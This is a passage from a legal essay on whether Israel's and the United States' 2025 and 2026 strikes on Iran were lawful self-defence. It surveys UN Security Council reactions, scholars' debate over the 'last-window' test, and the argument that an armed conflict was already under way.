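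South Korea might one day want a wider right to strike first, because its neighbour North Korea is hostile and has already built nuclear weapons. Its ambassador, Mr. Hwang, mentioned North Korea and shared the concern about Iran's enrichment, but he opposed a military solution and told the Council that "a narrow but vital window for diplomacy still remains". He therefore disagreed with Israel about necessity, whatever he thought about imminence.

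In these first reactions, the fifteen members were responding only to what Israel had announced in public, because they spoke before Danon did and four days before Sa'ar's letter. They had further chances to answer Israel's case on 20, 22 and 24 June.

### The reactions to the American raid

On 22 June the American delegate told the Council that the raid was meant to remove a "long-standing but rapidly escalating" danger and to help Israel. According to Galbraith, six states besides Iran doubted or denied that the raid was lawful (Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone), and only Israel clearly supported it.

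Sierra Leone gave the most precise legal reason. The United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Marks ‘Perilous Turn’*, an official summary of the meeting, quotes the country's delegate as finding no "clear invocation of the right of self-defense in response to an imminent attack". He was right, because the United States claimed self-defence but did not base that claim on an imminent attack. Sierra Leone had used the same standard in 1981.

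Other governments reacted more mildly to the American raid than they had to Israel's attack nine days earlier. Kuwait, again speaking for the Gulf states, called for an immediate end to military action. Guyana, which had said on 13 June that Israel's attack contravened the Charter's principles, warned against a "tit for tat loop of violence". The UN's summary does not record either of them calling the American raid unlawful.

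These governments probably did not change their legal views in nine days. The American claim depended on Israel's, so a government that thought Israel had broken the law on 13 June had good reason to think the same of the United States on 22 June. They more likely used milder language because accusing the United States is riskier than accusing Israel. Mild language from any government that month may therefore not reflect its legal opinion.

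### What the Council and the IAEA Board adopted

The Security Council did not adopt a resolution on either country's strikes. On 22 June, China's delegate urged the Council to support a draft by Russia, China and Pakistan that would have condemned the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Two days later, Russia announced an updated version that would take account of the ceasefire, according to the United Nations' *Diplomacy, Dialogue, Verification Remain Best Option*. The United States could have vetoed any condemnation, so the lack of a resolution is very weak evidence of what the other fourteen members thought.

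On 12 June, before the bombing, the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted its resolution finding that Iran had failed many times since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Sa'ar cited this finding in his letter. He did not mention that the Board, as Galbraith notes, also supported a diplomatic solution in the same resolution, including the American talks with Iran. Even a clear finding against Iran could not have authorised force, because only the Security Council can do that. The Board did not pass a resolution condemning the attacks.

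Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council on 13 June that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked, regardless of the context or circumstances". He cited two resolutions of the agency's full membership, under which an armed attack on a nuclear facility "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the principles of the UN Charter. Israel could reply that Iran's facilities were not devoted to peaceful purposes. France, Denmark and Slovenia pointed out that the agency could not confirm that Iran's program was entirely peaceful.

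### From 15–0 to a divided Council

In 1981 every member of the Council voted to condemn Israel. In 2025 six of the fifteen members called Israel's attack unlawful in their speeches, and the Council adopted no resolution.

Western governments' positions changed the most between 1981 and 2025. Britain had called Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak a grave breach of international law, but it did not say whether the 2025 attack on Iran was lawful. France, which had objected in 1981 to letting states judge one another's intentions, affirmed Israel's right to protect itself in 2025. The United States had voted to condemn the Osirak raid, but it joined the bombing of Iran. Pakistan and Sierra Leone took much the same view both times.

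The facts before the Council also differed. In 1981 most speakers believed that Iraq had no weapons program. In 2025 the agency's Board had just found against Iran, and Bonnafont said Iran's program was more advanced than ever and had "no credible civilian justification". He also complained that Iran was sending drones and missiles to Russia for its war in Ukraine.

These differences help explain why European governments were reluctant to take Iran's side, but they do not show that an attack was near. In 1981, the Security Council's Western members could condemn Israel without deciding whether a state may bomb a real weapons program. The Western members in 2025 faced that harder question and did not answer it.

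A supporter of the last-window test could argue that leaving the question open amounts to acceptance. The conditions for acquiescence are much easier to meet here than after al-Kibar, because Israel admitted the attack and gave its reasons, governments knew the main facts, and the Council met four times in twelve days. Britain had an obvious opportunity to object if it still thought such a strike was a grave breach.

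But acquiescence matters most when no state has objected. At least fifteen governments besides Iran called Israel's attack unlawful, including Iran's neighbours across the Gulf and two permanent members of the Security Council. A change in customary law needs general acceptance, so silence from Britain or Denmark cannot negate those protests.

The governments that avoided the legal question also did not act as if they accepted Israel's case. Israel argued that diplomacy had failed, but Denmark and Slovenia wanted the talks with Iran to continue, and Denmark urged all parties to obey the Charter. Danon had told the Council that Israel came "not for permission, but for recognition" of its right to defend itself from annihilation. Some states came closest to giving that recognition by affirming a general right of self-defense, but they did not apply it to the attack.

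The objections of June 2025 are less informative about what imminence means than the speeches of 1981, because most critics cited the ban on force, the danger of bombing nuclear sites, or the timing of the attack two days before the talks. Only Sierra Leone clearly judged a strike by whether an attack was imminent, and it was speaking about the American raid.

The protests are good evidence that many states still consider such strikes unlawful, but they don't establish how close an attack must be before a state may strike first. Britain's reticence weakens the claim that Western governments would again treat the bombing of a suspected weapons program as a clear breach, but it doesn't show that they now consider it lawful.

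## Legal scholars' application of the last-window test to the 2025 strikes

Legal scholars immediately took up the question of whether Israel faced its last chance to act in June 2025, which most governments avoided answering. Just Security reports that Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, published a post within hours of the first strikes arguing that they were almost certainly illegal. On 16 June, Michael Schmitt applied his own test in detail. Israel had not yet written to the Security Council, so he worked from Israeli leaders' public statements. Israel gave its fullest account later in *Operation “Rising Lion”*, a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper updated that August.

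W. Casey Biggerstaff, a lieutenant colonel who teaches law at West Point, surveyed the debate in *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* (Articles of War, 2025). Although the scholars reached different conclusions, none denied that a nuclear attack on Israel would be an armed attack, and all treated self-defence as the only possible justification for the strikes. They disagreed mainly about necessity. To meet Schmitt's version of that requirement, Israel had to show that Iran intended to attack and was able to, that Israel's last chance to prevent the attack was about to pass, and that peaceful means had run out.

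### Intent

In 2003 Schmitt required that the prospective attacker be irrevocably committed to attacking. The June 2025 strikes meet this requirement only if Iran's leaders had already decided to use a nuclear weapon against Israel once they had one.

Iran's leaders had threatened Israel. Schmitt, in Articles of War, quotes the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who in 2010 predicted Israel's "obliteration", in 2015 said it would not see the next 25 years, and in May 2025 called for its eradication. The Israeli ministry wrote in a paper reprinted in the law journal JUSTICE that Iran had turned this aim into an operational plan with gradual phases. Gilad Noam, Israel's deputy attorney general, described the threat as one "that Iran intended to carry out", according to The Jerusalem Post.

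The main evidence on the other side came from the United States, Israel's closest ally. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that American agencies still believed that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not authorised the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons in public, which had probably emboldened the weapons' supporters inside the government, and that no other state without nuclear weapons had ever held so much enriched uranium.

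Although Gabbard was describing a decision to build a bomb and the test concerns a decision to use one, her statement is still relevant, because a leader who has not decided to build a weapon can hardly be irrevocably committed to using it.

Schmitt thought Israel could still reasonably infer the intent. If a country's leaders keep calling for another's destruction and seem to be acquiring the means, he argued, their target may take them at their word. Any doubt about whether they mean it "should be shouldered by the side making the threatening statement". He also gave a state more leeway when a mistake could destroy it.

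Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, replied in Just Security's *Indefensible* that this inference "defies common sense". Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and Iran has none, so an Iranian nuclear attack would lead to Iran's destruction, and Iran's leaders want above all to survive. Haque added that Khamenei had said for years that Iran did not want nuclear weapons and that using them would be contrary to Islam. Anyone who relies on Khamenei's threats as proof of intent has to explain why those statements count for less.

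Deterrence gives strong reason to doubt that a government that wants to stay in power would attack deliberately. It gives less reason to rule out an attack prompted by a false alarm, or one launched in a crisis in which Iran's leaders expected to lose power anyway. Those would be real dangers if Iran had a bomb, but a government that might use one by mistake or in desperation has not committed itself to an attack.

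In Articles of War, Nicholas Tsagourias relied on conduct as well as words, treating attacks on Israel by Iran and the groups it supports as proof of a sustained intent to harm Israel. Haque answered that Iran's missile attacks of April and October 2024 were unlawful reprisals for particular Israeli operations. Schmitt's own chronology fits that description, since Israel had struck an Iranian consular building in Damascus before the April attack and killed a Hamas leader in Tehran before the October one. Iran's record shows that it will fire conventional missiles at Israel when provoked, but this is weak evidence that it would start a nuclear war.

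Schmitt's rule about doubt also greatly changes his test. In 2003 he required an attack that was "almost certainly going to occur", but in 2025 he asked only that Israel's inference be "not unreasonable", a standard that a government can meet even when what it infers is far from certain. Like the American letter to the Security Council, the rule reverses the burden of proof that the judges applied in the Oil Platforms case.

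### Capability

Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon in June 2025. Estimates of how close it was ranged from days to a year, but they mostly concerned different steps toward a weapon.

The estimate of days was for producing weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to about 90%. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since 2021. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the lower levels, and the Israeli ministry wrote in JUSTICE that less than 1% of the effort remained.

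A complete weapon would have taken longer. In April 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran did not have one but had the material for a few warheads, and that building one would be "a matter of months, not years", as Tsagourias quotes him. On the day of the attack, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce a weapon "within a few months" or in a year, according to JUSTICE.

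The two sides disagreed most about whether Iran was working on the weapon itself. On 13 June the Israeli military announced in *Information on the Iranian Nuclear Project* that Iranian scientists were secretly developing every component of a bomb and had recently sped up this work. The ministry later listed some of the work in JUSTICE, including work on uranium metal for the core, devices to start the chain reaction, and detonation systems.

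The IAEA had reported in May that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear program. *Israel's Illegal War on Iran*, by the Canadian advocacy group CJPME, quotes that finding and notes that 19 of the 35 members of the agency's board voted for the resolution against Iran on 12 June. In it, the board said the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. The report and the resolution are compatible, because inspectors may find no sign of a secret program and still be unable to rule one out. The ministry added that designing a weapon falls outside the IAEA's mandate, so its inspectors might not have seen the work. That is a fair point, but it leaves Israeli intelligence, which outsiders could not check, as the main evidence.

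On either account, Iran could not yet attack Israel with a nuclear weapon. Schmitt argued in Articles of War that it was nonetheless "not unreasonable to extend the condition of capability" to a weapon that Iran was likely to acquire in the near term, especially one it could easily put beyond the reach of bombs.

Kevin Jon Heller objected in Opinio Juris that Schmitt had been stricter with Russia. In February 2022, Schmitt had rejected Russia's claim that it invaded Ukraine in self-defence. He listed the "capability to mount an armed attack" as an essential element, and wrote that force lacking any of the elements was preventive and unlawful. Heller argued that if Schmitt had applied that standard to Israel, he would have had to call both the Israeli and the American strikes unlawful.

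Heller is right that the two posts differ, but the change mattered less in the Russian case than his comparison might suggest. As he acknowledges, Russia's claim failed because Ukraine had not decided to attack, so Schmitt had no reason in 2022 to consider a nearly finished weapon. There is also a practical argument for the change. If a state can hide a bomb as soon as it is finished, a defender who must wait until then will always be too late, and the test would be useless against the weapons that most worry its supporters.

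Schmitt, however, wrote in a later Articles of War post, *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025), that a state may not use force "solely because another State is about to acquire a threatening capability". If the second element of his test is changed so that a likely future capability is enough, only proof of intent separates a lawful strike from the kind he rules out in that post, and Israel had less evidence of intent than of any other element.

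The Israeli ministry seems to have recognized the difficulty. In his June letter, Sa'ar had described a last chance to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. In its paper, as JUSTICE printed it, the ministry denies that the operation was "preventive self-defense" or responded only to the coming acquisition of a weapon. It says the aim was to stop Iran from "obtaining and deploying" nuclear weapons as part of a program to annihilate Israel. This fits the last-window test better than Sa'ar's letter does, but it commits Israel to proving that Iran had such a program.

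Two other defenders of the strikes, Steven Zipperstein and Andrew Tucker, would relieve Israel of that burden. They argued in JUSTICE that the mere existence of Iranian warheads would have been an imminent threat. By that reasoning, any state could bomb a hostile neighbour for owning nuclear weapons, whatever the neighbour planned to do with them.

### The window

Schmitt argued in Articles of War that the window was closing because Iran could conceal a weapon. Iran could assemble one quickly and without Israel's knowledge, and once Iran had moved it underground, it would usually be too late to act. The last date for a strike, W, would therefore come before Iran finished its first bomb, and Israel would not know the exact date.

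The ministry wrote in JUSTICE that Iran had spread the parts of its program across military bases, tunnels and built-up areas, so Israel might not be able to tell when each part was complete or when Iran began assembling them. On this account, Israel had to act before it saw the final step because it might never see it.

This is the best argument for the window, and it has some force for any weapon small enough to hide. But it does not explain why the window was closing in June. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs, and the ministry wrote that Iran had accumulated about half of its stockpile in the previous six months, so Iran already had enough for four or five bombs in December 2024. If the danger was that Iran would secretly turn its uranium into a bomb, Israel had faced it for at least half a year. The ministry said that the change was in the work on components,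 but Israel did not publish evidence that would let others date it.

Federica D'Alessandra, an international lawyer, suggested a narrower test in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, based on whether Iran was actively assembling a weapon. She added that Israel bears the burden of showing this and must provide enough information to support its case. Tsagourias was more generous in Articles of War, writing that governments often cannot publish intelligence and that nobody should automatically dismiss their claims for that reason. That is sensible advice about whether to believe a government, but it does not satisfy a burden of proof.

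Israel also had a more ordinary reason to act in June, which was that Iran was vulnerable. The ministry acknowledged in JUSTICE that Israel had weakened Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran's air defences, that Iran had lost an ally when the Assad government fell in Syria, and that Iran was trying to reverse these losses. Defence minister Israel Katz said that Iran was "more exposed than ever" to attack. In a statement that Tsagourias quotes, the Israeli military called this "the most appropriate time".

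Katz's remark shows only that attacking had become easier, but Israel would have had to show that it was about to lose the ability to defend itself. Military advantage is still relevant to W. Israel's advantage might have faded over the following year, making a later strike harder and less likely to work. If it had become hard enough, a later strike would have been no real option.

Davit Khachatryan, a lecturer in international law, examined the same elements in Völkerrechtsblog's *Israel's Rising Lion* (2025) and found no public evidence that the last window had arrived. Events after the war have not settled the question. Inspectors could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). If Iran kept that material, the strikes did not remove the danger that Schmitt described, although they may have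 delayed it by destroying the equipment and killing the people Iran needed to make a weapon.

### Peaceful means

Schmitt considered this the harder part of Israel's case. President Donald Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal. Israel attacked on the 61st day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman.

Those who think diplomacy was finished can point to Iran's announcement, reported by Schmitt, that it would respond to the IAEA resolution by building a new enrichment plant "in a secure location". Israel's ambassador in Washington said his government had encouraged the talks but had always been sceptical, because Iran had no intention of giving up its program. Zipperstein and Tucker wrote in JUSTICE that no critic had offered a credible alternative that would have removed the threat with less harm.

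The critics did not have to offer an alternative to force, since the state using force must show that it had no other choice. In any case, there were two alternatives. One was the scheduled meeting in Oman. The other, as Schmitt himself points out, was the Security Council, because the IAEA's statute required its board to refer its finding there and to the General Assembly. Both might well have failed, but that possibility alone does not justify a state in skipping them.

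Trump's deadline is weak support for Israel's case. He set it as a bargaining tactic in American negotiations, and his officials had arranged to keep talking after it passed. Before the strikes, he said he did not want the Israelis to go in because "that would blow it". Schmitt raises the possibility that the Oman meeting was a deception to put Iran off its guard. If so, Israel had no real meeting to wait for, but neither Israel nor the United States could claim to have exhausted diplomacy in good faith.

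If Iran needed months to build a weapon, as Israel itself estimated, waiting two days for the talks would have added little to the nuclear threat. Israel might have lost the element of surprise by waiting, and Schmitt notes that Iran was probably less alert during the talks. But that is a reason to attack during negotiations, which is a difficult argument for a state that has to show negotiations were useless.

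### What the scholars concluded

In late June, Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, argued at the Lieber Institute that the strikes were closer to preventive war than to any current reading of self-defence. The table lists his conclusion and those of the other scholars.

| Author | Basis of the conclusion | Were the strikes lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsagourias | Imminence judged by context, and by time as well | Yes |
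| Zipperstein and Tucker | Ongoing attacks, and separately an imminent threat | Yes |
| Schmitt | Last-window test, read liberally | Arguable either way |
| Biggerstaff | Past and expected attacks form one campaign | Arguable, as far as timing goes |
| Milanovic | No imminent attack, and even the broadest test failed | No |
| Khachatryan | Intent and last window unproved | No |
| Haque | No actual or imminent attack | No |
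| Heller | The last-window test is not the law | No |
| Gill | Not self-defence even on a broad reading | No |

Tsagourias's conclusion is the most surprising of these, because he found the attack lawful even if imminence means closeness in time. Schmitt, who was also sympathetic to Israel, wrote that the strikes failed the traditional test. Tsagourias relied partly on Grossi's "months, not years", but Grossi was estimating when Iran might have a weapon, not when it might attack.

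The later journal articles mostly agree with the critics. *Weapons of Legal Justification* (Naderi, 2026), published in an Iranian law review, finds that the threats Israel cited were prospective rather than imminent. *Retaliatory sovereignty* (Iruobe and Uhumuavbi, 2026), a peer-reviewed article, argues that states are turning imminence into a flexible category and may come to treat force without a demonstrable imminent attack as normal. A group of scholars also signed an open letter on Völkerrechtsblog calling the strikes illegal, but the number of signatories is weak evidence on the legal question, and they are not a random sample of lawyers.

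### Disputes about law and disputes about fact

Heller and Schmitt disagree about the law, so new intelligence could not resolve their dispute. Heller would call the attack unlawful even if he accepted everything Israel said about Iran's program, because no nuclear attack was close in time.

Milanovic and Schmitt disagree mostly about the facts and how well a state must prove them. Milanovic rejects the last-window test but assumed for the sake of argument that it was good law. Al Jazeera's *Are Israel’s attacks against Iran legal?* quotes him as finding "little evidence" that Iran had irrevocably committed itself to a nuclear attack, and he could not see how force that day was the only option. A recording of Iran's leaders planning a nuclear strike might have changed his answer on intent. Evidence of this kind could also change Khachatryan's analysis.

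Haque and Schmitt agree on most of the evidence about what Iran's leaders wanted, including the threats and the American assessment. They disagree on the legal question of which state should get the benefit of the remaining doubt. Schmitt would count Iran's threats against it unless there is good reason to disbelieve them, while Haque wants Israel to produce evidence of a coming attack.

If Israel published its intelligence and everything it said about components proved true, the case on capability would be stronger, and the evidence might explain why the strikes came in June. It still would not show that Iran had decided to attack or that the talks were bound to fail.

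Schmitt moved the argument back towards the law on 27 June, when he conceded that the last-window test is a "reinterpretation" of the older right. He defended it as "interpretive adaptation", by which states may adjust a vague rule to circumstances that nobody foresaw when it formed. He set three limits:

- the state must act in good faith;
- its reading must respect the purpose of the rule, which is to balance the avoidance of war against the need for defence;
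- the reading must not be absurd.

By conceding this, Schmitt states his position more honestly but also makes it easier to challenge. A reading that widens an exception needs other states' agreement, and few had given it. Schmitt argues that vague rules leave each state room to interpret them, but the judges in the Oil Platforms case allowed no such discretion over necessity. His limits would also exclude very little, since a government that sincerely feared Iran would meet the first and could easily argue that it met the others.

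### Immediacy and counterproliferation

Biggerstaff proposed that the better question was immediacy rather than imminence. Immediacy concerns whether a response comes too late after an attack has begun. On this view, if Iran's missile attacks of 2024 and the attacks it expected to make later were parts of one campaign, Israel was already under attack in June 2025 and could respond as long as more attacks were reasonably foreseeable. Iran's lack of a nuclear weapon would not matter, because the next attack could be conventional.

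Biggerstaff drew on Roberto Ago, who wrote in a 1980 report for the UN that when an attack consists of "a number of successive acts", lawyers should consider the acts as a whole when judging the timing of the response. But Biggerstaff admits it is disputable whether Iran's attacks formed one campaign, and the last missile attack had been eight months earlier. He rejects the separate argument that an armed conflict already under way provided a legal basis for using force.

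If the attacks Israel expected were conventional, it is not obvious why it needed to bomb enrichment plants to stop them. This is the hardest question, but Biggerstaff treats it as one of proportionality and leaves it aside.

Gill concluded that states have no separate right of "forcible counterproliferation", his term for destroying weapons of mass destruction before a hostile government acquires them. The reactions to the strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar do not support such a right. The ban on force is also a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart by agreement, so nearly all states would have to accept a new exception for it to become law.

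Gill was more open to the idea that a strike might be excusable though unlawful. His examples were the naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the al-Kibar raid. In each, he wrote, there was almost no chance of a negotiated settlement, and the states involved used no more force than the emergency required. He doubted that the 2025 strikes qualified, because talks were continuing and the attackers had killed military leaders and scientists and demanded "unconditional surrender". Schmitt, by contrast, thought it self-evident that the Israeli operation was proportionate. He measured it against the aim of stopping a nuclear attack, while Gill measured it against the aim of pushing Iran back into negotiations.

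### Whether the test can rule out a strike

Heller's broadest objection is that the last-window test is "devoid of clear limiting principles" and will encourage governments to present aggression as self-defence. In Opinio Juris he lists questions that its supporters have not answered: how likely it must be that the enemy will acquire the weapon, whether a less destructive weapon calls for more certainty, and how well protected a program must be before the defender may strike without waiting for it to succeed.

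Schmitt's conditions were much stricter when he first wrote them than when he applied them to Iran, so whether the charge is fair depends on the version of the test.

| Condition | As Schmitt first stated it | As he applied it in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An attacker irrevocably committed to a nearly certain attack | A reasonable inference from threats and nuclear progress |
| Capability | The ability to attack | The likely acquisition of that ability in the near term |
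| Window | The last chance for an effective defence | The chance might have closed had Israel waited |
| Peaceful means | Exhausted | Exhausted or unlikely to succeed, which was so if Israel was right about the talks |

The last-window test can rule out a strike. Under the stricter wording, the June 2025 strikes clearly fail it, because Iran could not launch a nuclear attack, nobody had shown that it was committed to one, and peaceful alternatives remained. Russia's 2022 claim, which Schmitt rejected, also clearly fails, and so would a strike on a friendly country's uranium plant.

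Under the looser wording, a hostile state with a secretive nuclear program and a habit of making threats would seem never to be safe from attack. Schmitt acknowledged that Israel's case needed "a somewhat liberal interpretation" of each condition, and even if each of the four was probably met, it may be unlikely that all of them were. If each had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance that all four were met would be only about 24%. The conditions are related, so the true figure would differ.

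Schmitt loosens the test further by tolerating more uncertainty about an enemy's abilities and intentions when the possible harm is greater. He gives no formula and requires the defender to act reasonably. But if a government simply multiplied the probability of an attack by the number of deaths, a 90% chance of losing 1,000 people and a 0.09% chance of losing a million would both come to 900 expected deaths. If the first justified a strike, so would the second, even though the feared attack would almost certainly never happen. The calculation would also have to include the people the strike itself would kill and the chance that it would provoke the attack.

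Heller believes that governments have knowingly abused the test, and cites the Israeli and American strikes as examples. He shows that their legal case was weak, but proving bad faith would take evidence of what the two governments privately believed. The danger of honest error is easier to establish, because Israel's leaders could sincerely think time was running out, and under the looser version of the test nobody could show they were wrong, before or after the strike.

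Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen wrote in Just Security that Israel appeared to claim another "last window of opportunity" for its attack on Iran in February 2026, and they list Schmitt among the critics of that attack. The second claim came only eight months after the first. A state can in principle have a second last chance, because its enemy may rebuild, but the test does little to restrain a government that can meet it so often.

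## The argument that an armed conflict was already under way, and the 2026 war

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. This time they mainly argued that they were already in an armed conflict with Iran, so the new strikes were part of that conflict and did not have to respond to an imminent attack. This argument does not depend on a closing window. Israeli officials had also used it in June 2025, alongside the claim that their last chance to act was passing.

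If the argument is right, most of the dispute about imminence is irrelevant. Suppose that countries N and D, from the workshop and tunnel example, fired missiles at each other for twelve days last summer and then stopped. Under the argument, D may bomb N's workshop today if it shows that N started the war and that the war has not ended. D does not also have to show when N would attack or when D would lose its chance to prevent the attack.

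### Dinstein's view of war

The argument is associated with the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein. He held that necessity and proportionality govern a state's decision to go to war in self-defence, but not each later operation. In a passage that Just Security quotes, he wrote that a state may fight such a war "until the enemy is utterly crushed". The argument makes sense in the middle of a large war. For example, nobody expects Ukraine to prove that a Russian attack is imminent before shelling an ammunition depot.

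Other scholars, including Christopher Greenwood and Judith Gardam, believe that necessity and proportionality limit the defender for as long as the war lasts. Ken Watkin, formerly the senior lawyer of the Canadian forces, compares the two views in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He notes that Greenwood expected these limits to matter less as the fighting became more extensive. Under Dinstein's theory, a state is free of these limits only once fighting has grown from incidents into war, and it must still judge at the outset whether war is a proportionate response.

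### How the argument entered the debate in June 2025

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany gave the fullest early version two days after Israel's first strikes, in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). They agreed with the critics that force against a threat that is not imminent is probably unlawful. But they thought that Israel and Iran had been at war since October 2023, for three reasons:

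- armed groups that Iran supported had been attacking Israel for at least 20 months;
- Iran had twice fired missiles at Israel, in connection with that fighting;
- Iran's leaders kept threatening to attack again.

Cohen and Shany took a more limited position than Dinstein. They wrote that Israel's strikes still had to be necessary and proportionate, but that a state already defending itself may respond to new threats that are "less than imminent", especially if they involve unconventional weapons. On this view, Iran's progress towards a bomb could justify a sharp escalation, though it could not have justified starting a war.

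Marko Milanovic replied that Israel's leaders had said their purpose was to stop a future nuclear attack, and he saw no reason to assess the strikes on a different basis. He also could not see how occasional missiles from Hezbollah or Yemen's Houthis made it necessary to bomb Iran's nuclear sites and kill its military leaders. His second point is harder to answer, because Cohen and Shany had accepted that necessity and proportionality still applied.

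Israeli officials soon made both arguments together. On 18 June Gilad Noam, the deputy attorney general, placed the operation within an "ongoing armed conflict" and called it "the last window of opportunity", according to The Jerusalem Post. In his letter with Danon the day before, foreign minister Gideon Sa'ar had mentioned an ongoing conflict only when promising that Israel would obey the law of armed conflict, and he might have meant the fighting that had begun on 13 June.

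By August Israel had made the last-window argument its fallback. In a paper reprinted in *JUSTICE* (2026), the Foreign Ministry argued first that the rules on resorting to force govern only the first phase of a conflict, so Israel did not need to satisfy them in June. It added that Israel would have satisfied them anyway, because it had acted within its last window.

The United States had not taken this argument as far. In her letter to the UN Security Council on 27 June, Dorothy Shea called Israel's attack "the latest stage of this international armed conflict", referring to a conflict between Iran and Israel. She still based the American raid on collective self-defence.

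### The explanations for the 2026 war

American and Iranian negotiators had held three rounds of indirect talks and were preparing for more in Vienna when the war began. Israel killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to Devdiscourse's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

American officials gave several reasons for the strikes in the first days of the war. President Trump said that the Iranians "were going to attack first". Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Iran might have retaliated against American troops if Israel had attacked alone, but later backed away from this. The White House did not mention an imminent attack in its report to Congress on 2 March, as Shany and Cohen point out in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned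 on 17 March and wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

US ambassador Michael Waltz set out the official case in the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He cited Article 51 and described the campaign as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that his government had addressed in June 2025. His account of the earlier statement was not quite accurate, since Shea had used the phrase for Israel's conflict with Iran. Waltz also claimed collective self-defence of Israel and wrote that the United States had again exhausted peaceful measures.

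Waltz wrote that any analysis of "the imminence, gravity and scope of the threat" must take account of decades of Iranian conduct, starting with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. He did not say that Iran had been about to attack. Past conduct is relevant to whether a government is likely to attack, but it does not help to establish when, so decades of hostile acts do not by themselves make a threat imminent in the ordinary sense.

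Sa'ar also wrote to the Council on 10 March. According to *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026), he described years of Iranian attacks as part of a continuing armed conflict, and then made a new last-window claim. He argued that Iran's nuclear and missile forces would soon have reached a point at which Israel could no longer intervene effectively, and that if Israel had waited, it would have permanently lost its ability to defend itself. This claim is closer to Michael Schmitt's test than Sa'ar's June 2025 letter was, because it concerns the loss of an effective defence. In June he had written only about the last chance to keep Iran from acquiring a bomb.

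The longest American statement came on 21 April from Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser. In the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), he wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". His argument had three steps:

1. Iran had attacked the United States and Israel, directly and through armed groups, which started an armed conflict.
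2. The conflict did not end in June 2025, because the parties had only paused it for negotiations.
3. A state in an ongoing conflict need not show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate, before each operation.

Rubinstein added that the American strikes would meet the tests of necessity and proportionality if those tests did apply. The Israeli military takes much the same position. The IDF page *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026, last updated in September), which uses the Israeli name for the campaign, denies that Israel started a new war.

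### Armed conflict and armed attack

Adil Haque objected in Just Security in June 2025 that the argument confuses two bodies of law. The law of armed conflict applies to both sides, whoever started the war. Lawyers define "armed conflict" broadly so that the law's protection of people caught in the fighting begins early and ends late, and capturing a single soldier may be enough to start an armed conflict. The right of self-defence depends on an armed attack, which lawyers define narrowly to keep the exception to the ban on using force small.

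Haque also pointed out that an armed conflict has two sides. If an existing conflict allowed Israel to attack Iran on 13 June 2025, it would also have allowed Iran to attack Israel on 12 June, which no defender of the strikes believes.

The defenders' best reply is that only the victim of the original attack has the right to keep fighting. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie take this view in a newspaper article quoted in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a post by the retired American general Charles Dunlap. They argue that the American right of self-defence lasts until Iran loses the will or the capacity to continue its aggression. This answers Haque's point about the two sides, but the defenders can then no longer claim that an armed conflict is enough. They have to prove that Iran committed the first armed attack and that the right to respond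 had not lapsed.

Brian Finucane, who had helped draft earlier American letters to the Council, compared the case with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, and nobody thinks this made the full-scale invasion of 2022 lawful. The comparison is effective against anyone who relies on the existing conflict alone, but less so against Corn and Kittrie, who would say that Russia was the original attacker.

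They would still have to say when Iran's original attack happened, and supporters of the argument give different dates. Cohen and Shany chose October 2023. A writer in Lawfare chose the exchange of missiles in 2024, and the Israeli ministry gave examples from 2018. Rubinstein wrote that Israel's conflict with Iran had been going on since at least 2024, and that the conflict behind the 2026 operations had lasted "at the very least, since June 2025".

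That last date does not support his argument, because Israel started the fighting that month. If the war began then, the right to continue it depends on whether the June strikes were lawful, which is again a question of imminence and the closing window. The 2024 date has a similar weakness, because Israeli strikes preceded both of Iran's missile attacks that year.

Dating the start of the conflict earlier makes it harder to connect the attacks with Iran. Rubinstein counted well over 100 attacks on American personnel in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, by Iranian forces and the groups they support. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not count arming a group as an armed attack. Dunlap replies that the United States has never accepted the Court's distinction between an armed attack and a lesser use of force, and that many small incidents may together amount to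 an armed attack, an argument several states have relied on. Even so, the response would have to aim to stop those incidents, and Haque noted that in June 2025 Israel was not bombing Iran's supply lines to the groups.

### Whether the ceasefire ended the war

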